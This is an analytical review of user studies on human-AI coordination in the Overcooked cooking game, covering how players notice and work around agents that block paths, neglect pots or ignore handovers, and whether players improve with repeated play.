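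The published scores probably understate how much jams lower a pair's score. The planning games lasted only 100 steps, and Carroll and colleagues multiplied the results by four to compare them with 400-step games. A pair that served one soup and then jammed would get credit for four, though it would have finished a full-length game with one.

Random actions would have broken these loops, but they would also have made the partner harder to predict and increased the computation needed for the search. A person can avoid this trade-off by noticing that the agent won't move out of the way and stepping aside until it has passed.

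### Giving way in the ring and keeping clear in the small kitchen

The 2019 paper has a short section on what happened when people encountered these habits. In it, Carroll and colleagues say they are speculating about behaviour they observed, so the section should count as informed opinion rather than a measured result.

In Coordination Ring, the self-play and population-trained agents kept colliding with anyone coming the other way until that person yielded. Turning round is a good workaround because it takes the player out of the agent's path. If the player then keeps walking in the agent's direction, in effect adopting its convention, the two won't meet head on again on the next lap.

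In Cramped Room, the same types of agent always went right and then down to serve a soup after picking it up. Going down, right and down again also works, but takes one more action because the cook has to turn to face the serving window. The agents stuck to the shorter route even when a person was blocking it by standing in the top right corner. Waiting a single step cancels the action saved, so going round would almost always have been better. The agents never learned to do this, presumably because a copy of the agent would rarely stand in that corner at the wrong moment.

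Carroll and colleagues report that people could figure this out and make sure they weren't in the way. Doing so takes more knowledge than giving way after a collision, because the player has to predict the agent's route, but a player who is already somewhere useful loses no time. It also leaves very little trace in the data. Since there is no collision or waiting to record, the agent looks like a better partner than it is.

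The human-aware agent beat the self-play agents by less with real people than with the proxy. The researchers guess that this is because people can learn to handle an awkward agent and the proxy can't, so the self-play agents gained most from having a human partner. This seems somewhat plausible, but the people and the proxy played with slightly different agents, because the researchers improved the training settings after the human study and updated only the simulations.

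### Which agents make way?

Strouse and colleagues measured how often each cook moved in the recorded games to look for signs of blocking. Their FCP agent moved in 35 percent of the 300 steps in an episode, and it moved more than the other agents in every kitchen except Forced Coordination. The researchers suggest that a cook who moves more is probably colliding less. Forced Coordination fits this interpretation because its cooks are in separate rooms and can't collide.

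But they didn't count collisions, and movement is an uncertain substitute. The argument works only if a failed step doesn't count as movement. An agent that does more of the cooking will also walk more, whether or not it is good at making way. Useless movement counts too. A participant in the CoMeDi study by Sarkar and colleagues complained about an agent that picked up a plate and went up and down with it, which this measure would treat as good coordination.

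FCP did much worse in the study by Yu and colleagues. Their volunteers said that the most annoying thing in Coordination Ring was players blocking each other. The FCP and TrajDiv agents tended to fetch a plate as soon as one pot was full and then wait beside the pot. A cook waiting there blocks the way around the narrow ring, though waiting is sensible in a kitchen with plenty of room. The agents didn't move for a player who was trying to get past, and if a player blocked their way to the dishes, they didn't go round the other way. Of the four agents, only HSP made way. The study's project page has videos of a person playing with each of them.

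A player can still get past a waiting agent by walking the long way round, since one cook in a loop blocks only its own tile. If the loop has eight tiles and the player wants the tile just beyond the agent, the direct route takes two steps and the other way takes six. The detour therefore saves time if the agent would otherwise hold the player up for more than four steps. A soup takes 20 steps to cook, so an agent that arrives early with its plate could easily stand there for longer than the detour takes. The detour doesn't help if the player needs the agent's own tile.

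The two findings about FCP are compatible. Strouse and colleagues compared it with self-play, population-play and human-aware agents, and it could move better than all of these and still get stuck. Yu and colleagues also tested a different FCP agent, which they trained themselves with a smaller pool of 36 partners taken from 12 training runs. They slowed their agents down too, which would make any jam feel longer.

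HSP's making way is somewhat surprising, since none of its hidden rewards directly concerns movement. Partners with strange goals may spend their time in strange places, which would give the HSP agent more practice with blocked paths. MEP agents made up the other half of its training pool, and the agent trained only with MEP partners didn't make way, which fits this explanation. But nobody tested the explanation directly, and the observation about making way comes from a summary of feedback in a kitchen where only 12 people played.

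Making way didn't determine which partner people preferred, either. In this kitchen the volunteers ranked MEP above HSP, and all four agents earned similar scores in the second stage. Yu and colleagues think the teams had reached the highest possible scores. If so, players had found ways to keep the blocking from lowering their scores, even though it annoyed them.

### Blocking in the CoMeDi user study

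Sarkar and colleagues asked players directly about blocking. They paid 25 people to play 20 games of 40 seconds each, in a session of about 40 minutes. Everyone played in Cramped Room first and then in Coordination Ring. In each kitchen, they played two games alone and then two with each of four agents, in random order.

The four agents were CoMeDi, SP, XP and ADAP. SP was trained by self-play, and the other three each learned from a different pool of conventions. XP's pool was made with CoMeDi's method but without mixed play, so its members could learn to sabotage games with unfamiliar partners. Training rewarded the members of ADAP's pool for choosing different actions from one another in the same situation, whether or not the difference mattered to a partner.

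After both games with an agent, participants rated eight statements on a seven-point scale, including "The AI agent frequently blocked my progress." Others covered whether the agent followed the player's lead and whether the player would like to work with it again.

The table gives the average score per game, counted in soups.

| Agent | Cramped Room | Coordination Ring |
|---|---|---|
| CoMeDi | 4.72 | 3.68 |
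| XP | 4.28 | 2.48 |
| SP | 3.68 | 2.08 |
| ADAP | 3.36 | 2.24 |

CoMeDi scored significantly higher than every other agent in both kitchens. In Coordination Ring, it also got the best ratings on every survey measure, including the one about blocking. Participants complained that SP and ADAP often blocked them there or stood idle. Sarkar and colleagues also had eight other people play in person with a human expert. Those pairs averaged 3.25 in the ring, slightly below CoMeDi (p = 0.045), but the comparison is rough because the participants and setting were different.

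CoMeDi beat the next best agent by 0.44 soups in Cramped Room and 1.20 in the ring. Sarkar and colleagues suggest that people may adapt quickly in Cramped Room because the agents' movements soon become clear, which would agree with what Carroll and colleagues saw there. The order of the kitchens doesn't easily explain the difference, because participants had already practised with awkward partners by the time they reached the ring, and any effect of that practice should have narrowed the gaps.

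It is harder to say how much of the lost soup blocking caused. An agent that freezes in the ring is in the way and does no work, so it would get a bad blocking rating and a low score even if the player could easily walk round it.

The agents' scores with copies of themselves help a little to separate weak cooking from poor teamwork with people. In the ring, SP served 3.47 soups with its copy and 2.08 with people, while ADAP served 1.90 with its copy and 2.24 with people. If the simulated games were as long as the human ones, SP was a reasonably competent cook that worked badly with people, while ADAP was mostly a weak cook. Players complained about blocking by both, but fixing it would probably have helped the SP teams more.

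CoMeDi could get stuck too. Sarkar and colleagues note that some agents in Cramped Room picked up an onion and relied on the person to fetch a plate. If the person didn't, the agent stood there holding the onion, because this situation had never come up in self-play. The player has to work out which job the agent is waiting for and do it, since stepping aside won't get it moving. One participant also felt that CoMeDi broke the flow after a while, which the researchers put down to its inability to remember the arrangement it and the player had settled into earlier in the game.

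### How do players notice?

The CoMeDi survey had an optional comment box after each partner, so Sarkar and colleagues could link each comment to one agent in one kitchen. Time is the most obvious cue in the comments. One participant wrote that ADAP had blocked the plates in Cramped Room for about seven seconds, more than a sixth of a game. Another said SP was fine for the first soup in Coordination Ring and then seemed to "freeze".

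A second cue is that the agent starts moving again as soon as the player does. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues wrote that some partners seemed to know they needed to go around, while others got "stuck" until the participant moved out of their way. This cue is particularly useful because the player also learns from it what to do next time.

Some players tried to work out why the agent was stuck. In Cramped Room, one player was holding a plate to collect a finished soup, but ADAP was in the way with an onion. The player guessed that it was trying to put the onion into the full pot. If so, the two were deadlocked, because the agent couldn't add its onion until someone took the soup out, and it was blocking the player who had the plate. The player wasn't blocking anything, so there was no path to clear. Walking somewhere else might still be worth trying, because it changes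 the joint state and could change what the agent does.

Players don't always agree on whether an agent's behavior is a problem. When SP waited in Cramped Room, one participant took it as a sign of trust and liked being left to deliver the soup. Others called the same agent slow or hesitant. A blocked path is also ambiguous, since an agent might in principle be blocking it to steer the player towards another job.

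Players can't always work around a problem they notice. Another participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues said some partners were so chaotic that there was no way to adapt to them. An agent that always takes the same route to the serving window is annoying, but a player can learn the route and stay off it. Adding random moves to an agent might therefore get it out of loops but make it harder to work with.

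Most surveys aren't designed to pick up these differences. Sarkar and colleagues ask directly about blocking, but other studies use more general questions. *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* has players rate, after each episode, how well they and the agent coordinated as a team. In *CooT* (2025), a study of agents that adapt to their partner from recent play, participants rank the agents by how well they cooperated. Players could give the same answer to either question for an agent that blocks the corridor and one that idles in a corner. Asking directly about blocking has a different drawback, because players may then start watching for it in their next partner.

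None of these studies reports when a player first notices a habit. Their evidence consists of comments, ratings and the researchers' observations. Eye tracking might help. *In the user's eyes we find trust* (2023) sets out a plan to relate players' gaze to their trust in an AI partner, but it uses a different game, in which a person and a robotic arm sort spoiled candy, and it concerns trust more than how players discover a habit.

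Researchers could use game records to estimate roughly when a player noticed an agent's habit. The interface in *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* logs both cooks' paths and every collision, so researchers could find the first time a player moved out of the way before the agent arrived. This would only show that the player had noticed by then, since they might have seen the habit earlier and decided it wasn't worth a detour.

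Researchers could also vary how much players have to work out about the agent's plans. *On the Utility of External Agent Intention Predictor for Human-AI Coordination* adds on-screen arrows that show the agent's predicted next moves. A player who sees an arrow pointing at their own tile can step aside before the first collision. If players with arrows still collided as often as players without them, the difficulty would be finding somewhere to go rather than predicting the agent's moves.

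## What do players do when an agent ignores part of the work?

An agent can stay out of the player's way and still leave a pot empty, put the wrong ingredient in a soup, or walk past an onion the player has set out for it. Players can do the neglected task themselves, switch to the agent's plan, hand the agent what it needs, or wait. Waiting only makes sense if the agent is busy and will get to the job eventually, so it won't help with an agent that never uses the bottom pot.

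Researchers have mostly counted what the agents did, so the evidence about players' responses comes largely from scores and comments.

### One pot ignored

In Asymmetric Advantages, both cooks can reach both pots, but the 2019 self-play agents used only the top one. Carroll and colleagues describe the agent waiting for its human partner to deliver a soup from the top pot when the person had decided to fill the bottom one.

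Players can spot this problem when an agent stands idle near a finished soup. Stepping aside won't get it moving. The easiest response is probably to serve the soup in the top pot first, which earns 20 points and gives the agent an empty pot to fill. The onions in the bottom pot will still be there afterwards.

The player then has to decide whether to keep using the bottom pot. Suppose filling a pot takes 12 steps and emptying it takes 3. With 20 steps of cooking, one pot produces a soup every 35 steps, or 11 in a 400-step episode. Two pots could produce 22 if the cooks kept up. Switching to the agent's one-pot plan is easy, but it halves the team's maximum output. A player in the right-hand room, close to the ingredients, could easily run the second pot alone, but a player in the left-hand room would have to walk a long way for every onion.

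In kitchens with two pots, Strouse and colleagues measured how evenly each cook used them. They took the difference between the two pots' shares of use, so 0 means equal use and 1 means the cook used only one pot. The difference was 0.11 for FCP, meaning a 55.5 percent share for its favoured pot, and 0.14 for people. All the other agents strongly favoured one pot.

That includes their human-aware agent, whereas the one Carroll and colleagues trained used both pots, depending on the situation. The later study had fewer human recordings, which may explain the difference.

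Two cooks with large gaps may still work very well together. If each keeps to a different pot, for example, both have a gap of 1. The average for people also can't show whether they moved to the neglected pot when their partner kept using the other. Someone who used the top pot with one agent and the bottom pot with the next could appear to use both equally.

### The wrong ingredient

Yu and colleagues saw their FCP agents settle on onion soup in a new kitchen called Distant Tomato. A soup made from three onions or three tomatoes is worth 20 points, and a soup that mixes the two is worth nothing. Tomato soup cooks in 10 steps instead of 20, but the extra walking still makes onion soup the better choice.

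An agent that only makes onion soup can ruin a tomato soup in one move. If the player has put two tomatoes in a pot and the agent adds an onion, the pot starts cooking a worthless soup. The rules describe no way to take an ingredient back out, so someone has to wait for the soup to cook, fetch a dish and carry the soup away before the pot can be used again. If the onion goes in after only one tomato, someone must first add a third ingredient to start the cooking.

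People in the study preferred to make different soups. The FCP, MEP and TrajDiv agents never chose to place a tomato and sometimes put onions in pots that already held tomatoes. The table shows averages for the scored games with people and the result of pairing each agent with a script that kept putting tomatoes in pots.

| | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong placements in a pot with tomatoes | 0.37 | 0.41 | 0.38 | 0.21 |
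| Correct placements in a pot with tomatoes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.41 |
| Points when the person preferred onions | 343.7 | 325.1 | 334.7 | 340.3 |
| Points with the tomato script | 15.6 | 20.1 | 23.3 | 277.9 |

FCP made only about one wrong placement every three games, but the table probably understates how often these agents would spoil tomato soups for someone who kept trying to make them. An agent can only spoil a tomato soup if someone has started one, and a player who sees an onion land among their tomatoes can avoid further harm by making onion soup from then on. Some volunteers had probably switched already, since the counts come from after the free play.

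Players who switched to onions gave up the choice of what to cook, but there is no sign that they lost points by going along with the agent's recipe. When people preferred onions, FCP teams scored slightly more than HSP teams. Across all the scored games in this kitchen, FCP averaged 351 points from one starting position and 321 from the other, while HSP averaged 332 and 306. Scores varied a lot between games, so FCP's lead may be chance.

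The script never switches, which can greatly reduce the number of soups. It averaged less than one soup per game with FCP and almost 14 with HSP. A person is unlikely to keep adding tomatoes through a whole game of spoiled soups, so this difference doesn't measure how much people benefit from HSP.

Training in this kitchen also directly rewarded HSP agents for helping with tomato soups. Agents earned 10 extra points for picking up a tomato when it would help complete an all-tomato pot and 5 for a good tomato placement, but lost 15 for putting a tomato in an empty pot. These rewards shrank to half their original size by the end of training. All four methods used them, but an agent had little chance to earn the bonuses unless its partners started tomato soups, which HSP's partners with unusual goals were more likely to do.

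It is therefore unclear how much HSP would help without the bonuses. The penalty also suggests that the agent probably won't put in the first tomato, so a player who wants tomato soup should do it. Even then, HSP isn't completely reliable, because it still made about half as many wrong placements as the others.

### The ignored middle pot

The second new kitchen, Many Orders, has three pots and accepts three recipes: all onions, all tomatoes, or one onion and two tomatoes. Each cook has a pot nearby, and the third pot is in the middle. To use the kitchen fully, the cooks have to keep the middle pot cooking as well as their own.

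Most participants said that only HSP picked up soups from all three pots, which matches the counts. The other agents concentrated on the pot in front of them, even when the player tried to use the middle one.

| | FCP | MEP | TrajDiv | HSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soups the agent took from the middle pot | 1.93 | 2.03 | 1.33 | 5.64 |
| Team's points per game | 316.8 | 320.6 | 323.5 | 382.5 |

An agent's habit of ignoring the middle pot may be harder to notice than waiting beside a pot, because the agent keeps working. The player can spot it when the agent leaves a finished soup in the middle pot and goes back to its usual one. The player can collect the soup, but has to leave their own pot. They could also use only the other two pots, which at least avoids filling one that nobody empties.

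Going along with the agent loses more points in Many Orders than in Distant Tomato, where the agent's favourite soup was also the best one to make. In Many Orders, the agent's plan leaves a third of the pots mostly unused. Teams without HSP scored about 60 points less, so their players evidently didn't make up for everything the agents neglected, despite the free practice beforehand.

The pot counts cover only the agents, so they don't show how many middle-pot soups the players served themselves. Some players may have taken over the pot completely and still scored less because they had too much to do. HSP may also have been better at other things in this kitchen, such as choosing ingredients, so the middle pot may not explain the whole difference in score.

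### Passing onions over the counter

In Counter Circuit, a player at the bottom can put onions on the middle counter for an agent at the top to collect and cook. If the agent ignores the onions, the player has wasted the time spent putting them there. A player who keeps trying also runs out of free counter tiles.

It is sensible for a player to test the agent with a single onion. If the agent collects it, the player can stay near the onion dispenser and keep passing. If the onion is still there after the agent has walked by a few times, the player can carry the next ones round the loop, which takes more walking but doesn't depend on the agent.

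Of the four agents that Yu and colleagues tested, only HSP could pass onions from the bottom and collect them at the top. Yu and colleagues note on their project page that HSP tended to go to the top after passing three onions. Three onions fill a pot, so the habit makes some sense, but a player at the top who expects a fourth will wait in vain. A player who knows about the habit could fetch a dish at that point, or go to the bottom and take over the passing.

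HSP teams averaged 158 and 155 points from the two starting positions. MEP teams came next with 137 and 135, about one soup less per game. FCP teams averaged 128 and 118, and TrajDiv teams averaged 113 and 105.

The researchers also tested the agents with a script that kept putting onions on the middle counter. HSP scored about 148 with it, compared with roughly 110 for MEP and TrajDiv and 72 for FCP from one of the two positions. With a different script that put dishes on the counters, HSP scored only 78.5 and the others between 53 and 57.2. A soup needs three onions but only one dish, so many of those dishes probably took up space, and handing items over helps only if the agent can use them soon.

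A player's speed can also affect which partners they prefer. One participant in the study by Strouse and colleagues moved more slowly than the agents and preferred partners who accepted tomatoes and plates from them. Handing items over left more of the walking to the faster cook. The participant found it difficult when partners "acted independently".

### Taking the job the agent leaves

Another participant in that study described splitting the roles with a partner for a whole episode. Depending on the kitchen, the partner seemed to choose a role, such as filling the pot, and stick with it. The participant then took the other role, plating and delivering the soup, because they thought this was the most efficient way to work.

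Taking over the ignored tasks works best when the agent reliably completes a whole subtask, so that the player can stop checking on it. The player also has to be able to reach the remaining work and finish it at roughly the agent's pace. In Asymmetric Advantages, the player on the left benefits if the agent keeps filling pots from the right-hand room. If the agent delivers soups instead, the player is left to fill the pots, and each cook does the job the other could do faster.

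A team can get the same score whether the player or the agent has the harder job. Suppose each soup takes 30 steps of onion work and 15 steps of dish work. If the agent handles the onions and the player handles the dishes, the team makes about 13 soups in 400 steps, and the player has time to spare. If they swap roles, the team still makes about 13 soups, but the player works constantly while the agent is idle half the time.

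The player could even do both jobs and make 8 soups without the agent, so a team score of 8 may mean that the agent contributed nothing. Scores in the game's real kitchens need a similar baseline. Carroll and colleagues estimated that one person working alone in Counter Circuit could earn roughly 180 points in 1,200 steps, or about three soups per normal 400-step episode. Their estimate for Asymmetric Advantages was 280 points, or between four and five soups per episode. A team needs to beat those figures before its score is much evidence that the agent helped.

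The scripted partners give some idea of how a flexible partner can cover for an agent that neglects part of the work. In three kitchens, Yu and colleagues used one script that only put ingredients in pots and another that split its time evenly between that and trying to deliver soup. The ingredients were onions in Asymmetric Advantages and tomatoes in the other two. The table shows HSP's lead, in points, over the best alternative agent.

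| Kitchen | Partner only fills pots | Partner fills pots and delivers |
|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 42.0 | 1.6 |
| Distant Tomato | 254.6 | 54.2 |
| Many Orders | 35.2 | −4.6 |

When a scripted partner only fills pots, the agent has to do everything else, and the differences between agents are large. When the partner also delivers, the stronger agents' lead shrinks in every kitchen and disappears in Many Orders. These scripts split their time between jobs regardless of what the agent needs. A person can notice those needs, so they could compensate more efficiently and make a weak agent look even better.

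Yet even with people, HSP teams kept their lead of about 60 points in Many Orders, possibly because the delivery script heads for any finished soup, while a person may stay near their own pot or miss the soup in the middle.

### Counting who relies on whom

In *Who is Helping Whom?*, Biswas, Palod and colleagues (2026) propose counting how often one cook's work depends on the other's. They use STRIPS, a notation from automated planning that lists the facts that must be true before each action (preconditions) and the facts the action makes true (effects).

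An interdependence is a pair of actions by different cooks in which the first action's effects meet preconditions of the second. In symbols, add(aⱼ) ⊆ pre(aᵢ), where cook j acts first and cook i later. For example, when one cook puts an onion on the counter, the effect is "onion on counter", which is a precondition for the other cook to pick it up.

The interdependence is constructive if it meets two further conditions:

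- The object ends up as part of the team's goal, as an onion does when it goes into a soup that the team serves.
- The object doesn't go round in a loop. The giver never gets it back in the same state, and the receiver hadn't already held it in that state.

An exchange counts if the agent passes an onion to the player, who cooks it. It doesn't count if the player puts the onion back on the counter and the agent takes it again. An onion that the player carries alone doesn't count either, however useful that is.

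Biswas and colleagues recruited 36 university students, five of them for a pilot, and paired them with FCP, MEP, HSP and COLE, another population-trained agent. They used the layouts Forced Coordination, where the cooks need each other, and Counter Circuit, where either can make soup alone. The "per soup" columns below divide the study's average counts by the number of soups, calculated at the usual 20 points per soup.

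| Agent | Counter Circuit: points | Constructive count | Per soup | Forced Coordination: points | Constructive count | Per soup |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COLE | 76.2 | 1.89 | 0.5 | 56.9 | 11.37 | 4.0 |
| MEP | 50.0 | 0.92 | 0.4 | 44.1 | 8.69 | 3.9 |
| HSP | 41.1 | 1.38 | 0.7 | 60.6 | 12.05 | 4.0 |
| FCP | 22.6 | 0.97 | 0.9 | 35.3 | 7.06 | 4.0 |

In Forced Coordination, scores rose with the number of constructive interdependencies (r = 0.81, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship), and Biswas and colleagues conclude that the score is a reliable sign of cooperation there. The kitchen's layout makes this relationship almost unavoidable, because every soup needs three onions and a dish from the other room, which makes four handovers. The averages are almost exactly four interdependencies per soup, so counting them adds little information beyond the score.

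Constructive interdependence is more informative in Counter Circuit, where the correlation was only 0.19. COLE teams scored the most, with about one constructive interdependence for every two soups. FCP teams had the most per soup but scored the least. The best COLE teams reached 120 points, or six soups, with an average of 3.79 constructive interdependences. Six soups take 18 onions, so the cooks must have carried most of them to the pots without passing them to each other.

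A high score can therefore come from a person and an agent working in parallel. They may still be coordinating well without passing anything, if each takes a pot and makes way for the other. On a strict reading of the definition, even one cook filling a pot for the other to empty might not count, because the soup is ready only after 20 steps of cooking, not as the immediate effect of anyone's action.

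The count also can't distinguish two productive cooks from one cook doing everything. An earlier version of *Who is Helping Whom?* (Biswas, Palod and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a person who completes the whole task while the agent stays out of the way. Two cooks making separate soups could get the same count of zero. To tell these cases apart, researchers would also need to record how many onions, dishes and deliveries each cook handled.

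Biswas and colleagues recorded how often handovers failed. They count any action that could set up the partner's next action, such as putting an onion on the counter, as an attempt to start an interdependence. In Counter Circuit, people made between 52 and 67 percent of these attempts. COLE failed to take up 70 percent of people's attempts, HSP 81 percent, MEP 82 percent and FCP 98 percent.

Some of these attempts probably weren't offers, since people also put onions down to free their hands for a dish. Even in Forced Coordination, where the agent has to rely on the player, between 37 and 41 percent of people's attempts failed. But the failure rates in Counter Circuit are much higher, so miscounted offers are unlikely to explain all of them. A player who leaves onions on the counter for FCP will probably have to carry them to the pot.

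HSP's poor result is surprising because it had succeeded at passing onions in the study by Yu and colleagues. The two studies' results differ even more with scripted partners. Biswas and colleagues paired each agent with a script that kept passing onions over the counter in Counter Circuit. HSP and FCP took none of the onions and scored zero, although HSP had scored about 148 with a similar script by Yu and colleagues. COLE missed 89 percent of the passes and averaged 36 points, while MEP missed 76 percent and averaged 43.

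The scores of zero suggest that something besides ignored onions went wrong. Either agent could have made soup alone in this kitchen, so it may have got stuck, perhaps with the script standing in its path. The script in the earlier study walked to a random free tile whenever it couldn't place an onion, which would have helped clear a jam. The two groups may also have used differently trained versions of HSP.

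In games with people, the earlier study's free practice and slowed-down agents could also explain the difference. Both would make it easier for players to learn which side of the counter HSP was working on and to have an onion ready when it came past. HSP did seem able to pass onions with people in that study, but it is doubtful that a new player would get the same help in a first game.

Biswas and colleagues also tried to train agents out of ignoring handovers. They added a reward for constructive interdependencies, weighted at 0.3, to the normal game reward and trained FCP, MEP and HSP for 5 million steps each. All three produced more constructive interdependencies during training, but their game scores stayed about the same, which suggests that more handovers don't necessarily lead to more soup. Agents trained this way might be more willing to take an onion from a player, but the researchers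 call the experiment preliminary and report only training results.

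## Do players get better with the same agent over repeated episodes?

Players probably do get better with the same agent, but most studies switch agents too soon to tell. In *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* (2023), 130 students played one round with each of two agents on every layout. The 40 players in *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* (2025) played six rounds, each with a different agent. Players in *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025) had only one game with each agent, although it lasted four minutes.

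A few studies paired players with the same agent more than once. Players in *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* (2022) went through a set of five agents twice, and players in *NestRL* (2026) had two rounds of five episodes with each agent. In *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, McDonald and Gonzalez (2026) kept people with one partner for 20 episodes, the longest run in the table below.

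| Study | Episodes with the same agent on the same layout | Other play in the session |
|---|---|---|
| Carroll and colleagues | 1 | Same type of agent in four other kitchens |
| Strouse and colleagues | 1 | 19 episodes with other agents or in other kitchens |
| *Tackling Cooperative Incompatibility for Zero-Shot Human-AI Coordination* | 1 | One round with another agent on the same layout, eight on other layouts |
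| *Improving Human-AI Coordination through Online Adversarial Training and Generative Models* | 1 | Five rounds with other agents |
| *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* | 1 (four minutes) | Solo tutorial, two games with other agents |
| Zhang and colleagues | 1 (200 steps) | Five episodes with other agents |
| *Conditional Imitation Learning for Multi-Agent Games* | 2 | Eight games with other agents |
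| Sarkar and colleagues | 2 | Two solo games, six with other agents on the same layout |
| Yu and colleagues | Free play, then 6 | Free play and 18 games with other agents |
| *CooT* | Up to 8 | 24 rounds with other agents |
| *NestRL* | Up to 10 | One practice episode, ten with rule-based agents |
| McDonald and Gonzalez | 20 | None |

*CooT* and *NestRL* are about agents that adapt to the player, so a rising score could come from either partner adapting. McDonald and Gonzalez used an agent that never changed, so any rise in score is easier to attribute to the player.

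A study with one episode per agent can only show learning within that episode. Partly for this reason, *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* uses four-minute games of 2,400 steps, instead of the usual 400, to leave more time to see a team adapt.

The two earliest studies can't show whether players improve over repeated episodes with the same agent, because Strouse and colleagues never repeated a type of agent on a layout and Carroll and colleagues changed the agent with each kitchen. Players in Carroll and colleagues' 2019 study could still learn that these agents don't give way and use that later, but a route they learned in one kitchen might not help in the next.

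Yu and colleagues had each player repeat the same pairing three times in each position, but they published averages over the repeats, which don't show whether players improved. An average of 160 could come from scores that rose from 140 to 160 to 180, stayed at 160, or fell from 180 to 160 to 140. The volunteers had also explored the agents beforehand, so much of their learning may have happened before the first scored game.

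### Twenty episodes with one partner

McDonald and Gonzalez built CoGrid, a library for making grid-based games, and the Multi-User Gymnasium, which runs such games as experiments in a web browser. To demonstrate the tools, they rebuilt Cramped Room and trained an agent for it by self-play. When paired with a copy of itself, the agent delivered about 7.5 soups per episode.

They recruited 29 people through Mechanical Turk to play with this agent, and 40 others to play in pairs. Each person played all 20 episodes with the same partner. They then excluded people who had been inactive at least 97.5 percent of the time or had been away from the web page for 90 percent of an episode. This left 23 people with the agent and 18 human pairs.

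Unlike the participants in 2019, people paired with the agent may not have known that their partner was an AI. Before playing, they saw a simulated waiting room for 5 to 25 seconds, as if the server were looking for another player. Afterwards, a questionnaire asked whether they thought their partner was a human or an AI.

The results differed between the two groups:

- Teams of a person and the agent delivered about the same number of soups throughout, with no statistically significant change, and did substantially worse than two copies of the agent.
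- Human pairs improved steadily.
- In the teams with the agent, the person delivered a growing share of the soups.

McDonald and Gonzalez suggest that people paired with the agent probably kept learning, but that this made little difference to the total because the agent could already do most of the work by itself. Two people who have just met have to develop a strategy from scratch, which leaves them more room to improve.

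This seems plausible, but the two groups also differ in other ways. The researchers recruited them separately, and a human pair has two people learning the controls while the other teams have one, which could explain some of the human pairs' steeper improvement. McDonald and Gonzalez present the studies as demonstrations of their tools, not as definitive experiments. They also call the stable score consistent with the 2019 findings, but nobody in that study played a second episode with the same agent, so it couldn't have shown whether scores were stable.

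They ran a similar demonstration with Slime Volleyball, a game in which two opponents try to land a ball on each other's side. They recruited 21 people to play against a trained agent and 22 to play against each other, for 30 points each. Rally length, their rough measure of skill, hardly changed in either group. Human pairs don't improve at every game in a short session, and the simplest explanation here is that people learned little. In Cramped Room, the growing share of deliveries suggests that people did change how they played.

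### How can players learn without the score rising?

The team's score counts soups delivered by either the person or the agent, so it can stay the same even if the person improves. In an early episode, the person might deliver one soup and the agent five. Later, each might deliver three. The person has taken on a different job and may have become better at arriving with a dish at the right moment, but the score is still six because the agent would have delivered the two extra soups anyway.

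Cramped Room has only one pot, so faster work often doesn't raise the score. With the numbers from the earlier two-pot example, one soup takes 35 steps, and the team can finish 11 in a 400-step episode. If the player learns to save one step on every soup, 12 soups would still take 408 steps, so the team still finishes 11. The player has to save two steps per soup before the score rises.

The average could also be flat because learning and boredom cancelled each other out. With 23 people, a small improvement could easily fail to reach statistical significance.

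Pay may also have mattered. McDonald and Gonzalez paid 3 cents for each dish delivered, up to $1.50, so the bonus stopped growing after 50 dishes. If every dish the team delivered counted, a team averaging five an episode would have reached the limit halfway through the experiment. After that, its players would have had no financial reason to get faster. Human pairs had the same limit and still improved, though they may have taken longer to reach it.

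The reason players started delivering more is less clear. They may have learned that the agent reliably filled the pot and left that job to it. This would be a workaround in this report's sense if the agent's habit caused the change. If this agent kept to one route to the serving window, as the 2019 agents did, players who delivered the soups themselves would also not have to keep out of its way.

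But they may have just become quicker with the keyboard and started reaching the dishes before the agent did. They may also have preferred delivering because it is the step that visibly earns the points, and players who thought the bonus depended on their own deliveries would have had another reason to prefer it. To tell which explanation is right, researchers could look at where players went while the pot was filling. A player who had learned the agent's routine would probably fetch a dish and wait out of its way, while one who had only become faster would still compete with it for onions.

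### Does human learning narrow the gap between agents?

Carroll and colleagues' human-aware agent outperformed the self-play agents by less when paired with people than when paired with the proxy. They guessed that this was because people had learned to handle the self-play agents.

When paired with people, the human-aware agent outscored both the self-play and population-trained agents in three of the five kitchens, and roughly matched the better of them in the other two. An analysis of variance, which compares the differences between groups with the variation within them, showed a significant effect of agent type, F(2,224) = 6.49, p < .01. The human-aware agent scored significantly higher than both the self-play agent (p = .01) and the population-trained one (p < .01).

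Including the games with uncooperative players weakens the result. The effect of agent type falls to F(2,250) = 4.10, and the lead over self-play just misses significance (p = .06). The paper also gives p < .01 for this F, but the value corresponds to a p of about .018.

The guess requires people to learn an agent's habits within an episode of about a minute, unless general lessons from earlier kitchens helped them.

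Another, simpler explanation is that the human-aware agent was unusually well prepared for the proxy, because the proxy and the agent's training partner came from two halves of the same recordings. Real people differ more from that training partner, so the agent's lead should shrink when they replace the proxy, even if they learn nothing during the game. The agents in the human study were also trained with slightly different settings, which may have contributed.

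Strouse and colleagues later compared self-play and human-aware agents with people, again in one-minute episodes. The human-aware agent still delivered significantly more soups, t(1707) = 4.5, p < .001. If people learned to work with the self-play agent in that minute, they didn't learn enough to close the gap.

The study by Yu and colleagues offers a fairer comparison between the proxy and people because neither FCP nor HSP used human recordings in training. If people generally make up for a less flexible partner, HSP's lead over FCP should be smaller with people than with the proxy. This doesn't directly test the 2019 guess, which was about other agents. The table shows HSP's lead in points, which is negative where FCP scored more. The positions are the agent's two possible starting places.

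| Kitchen | First position, proxy | First position, people | Second position, proxy | Second position, people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asymmetric Advantages | 17.5 | −3.3 | 13.3 | −2.5 |
| Coordination Ring | −1.3 | 0.5 | −0.4 | 8.2 |
| Counter Circuit | 11.5 | 30.3 | 13.9 | 36.9 |

The lead disappears in Asymmetric Advantages, as the guess would predict, but more than doubles in Counter Circuit. Coordination Ring provides little evidence either way, because the two agents were already level with the proxy.

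In Asymmetric Advantages, the results for the first position are safer to rely on, because HSP's published average and standard deviation with people in the second position are identical to TrajDiv's, which looks like a copying error.

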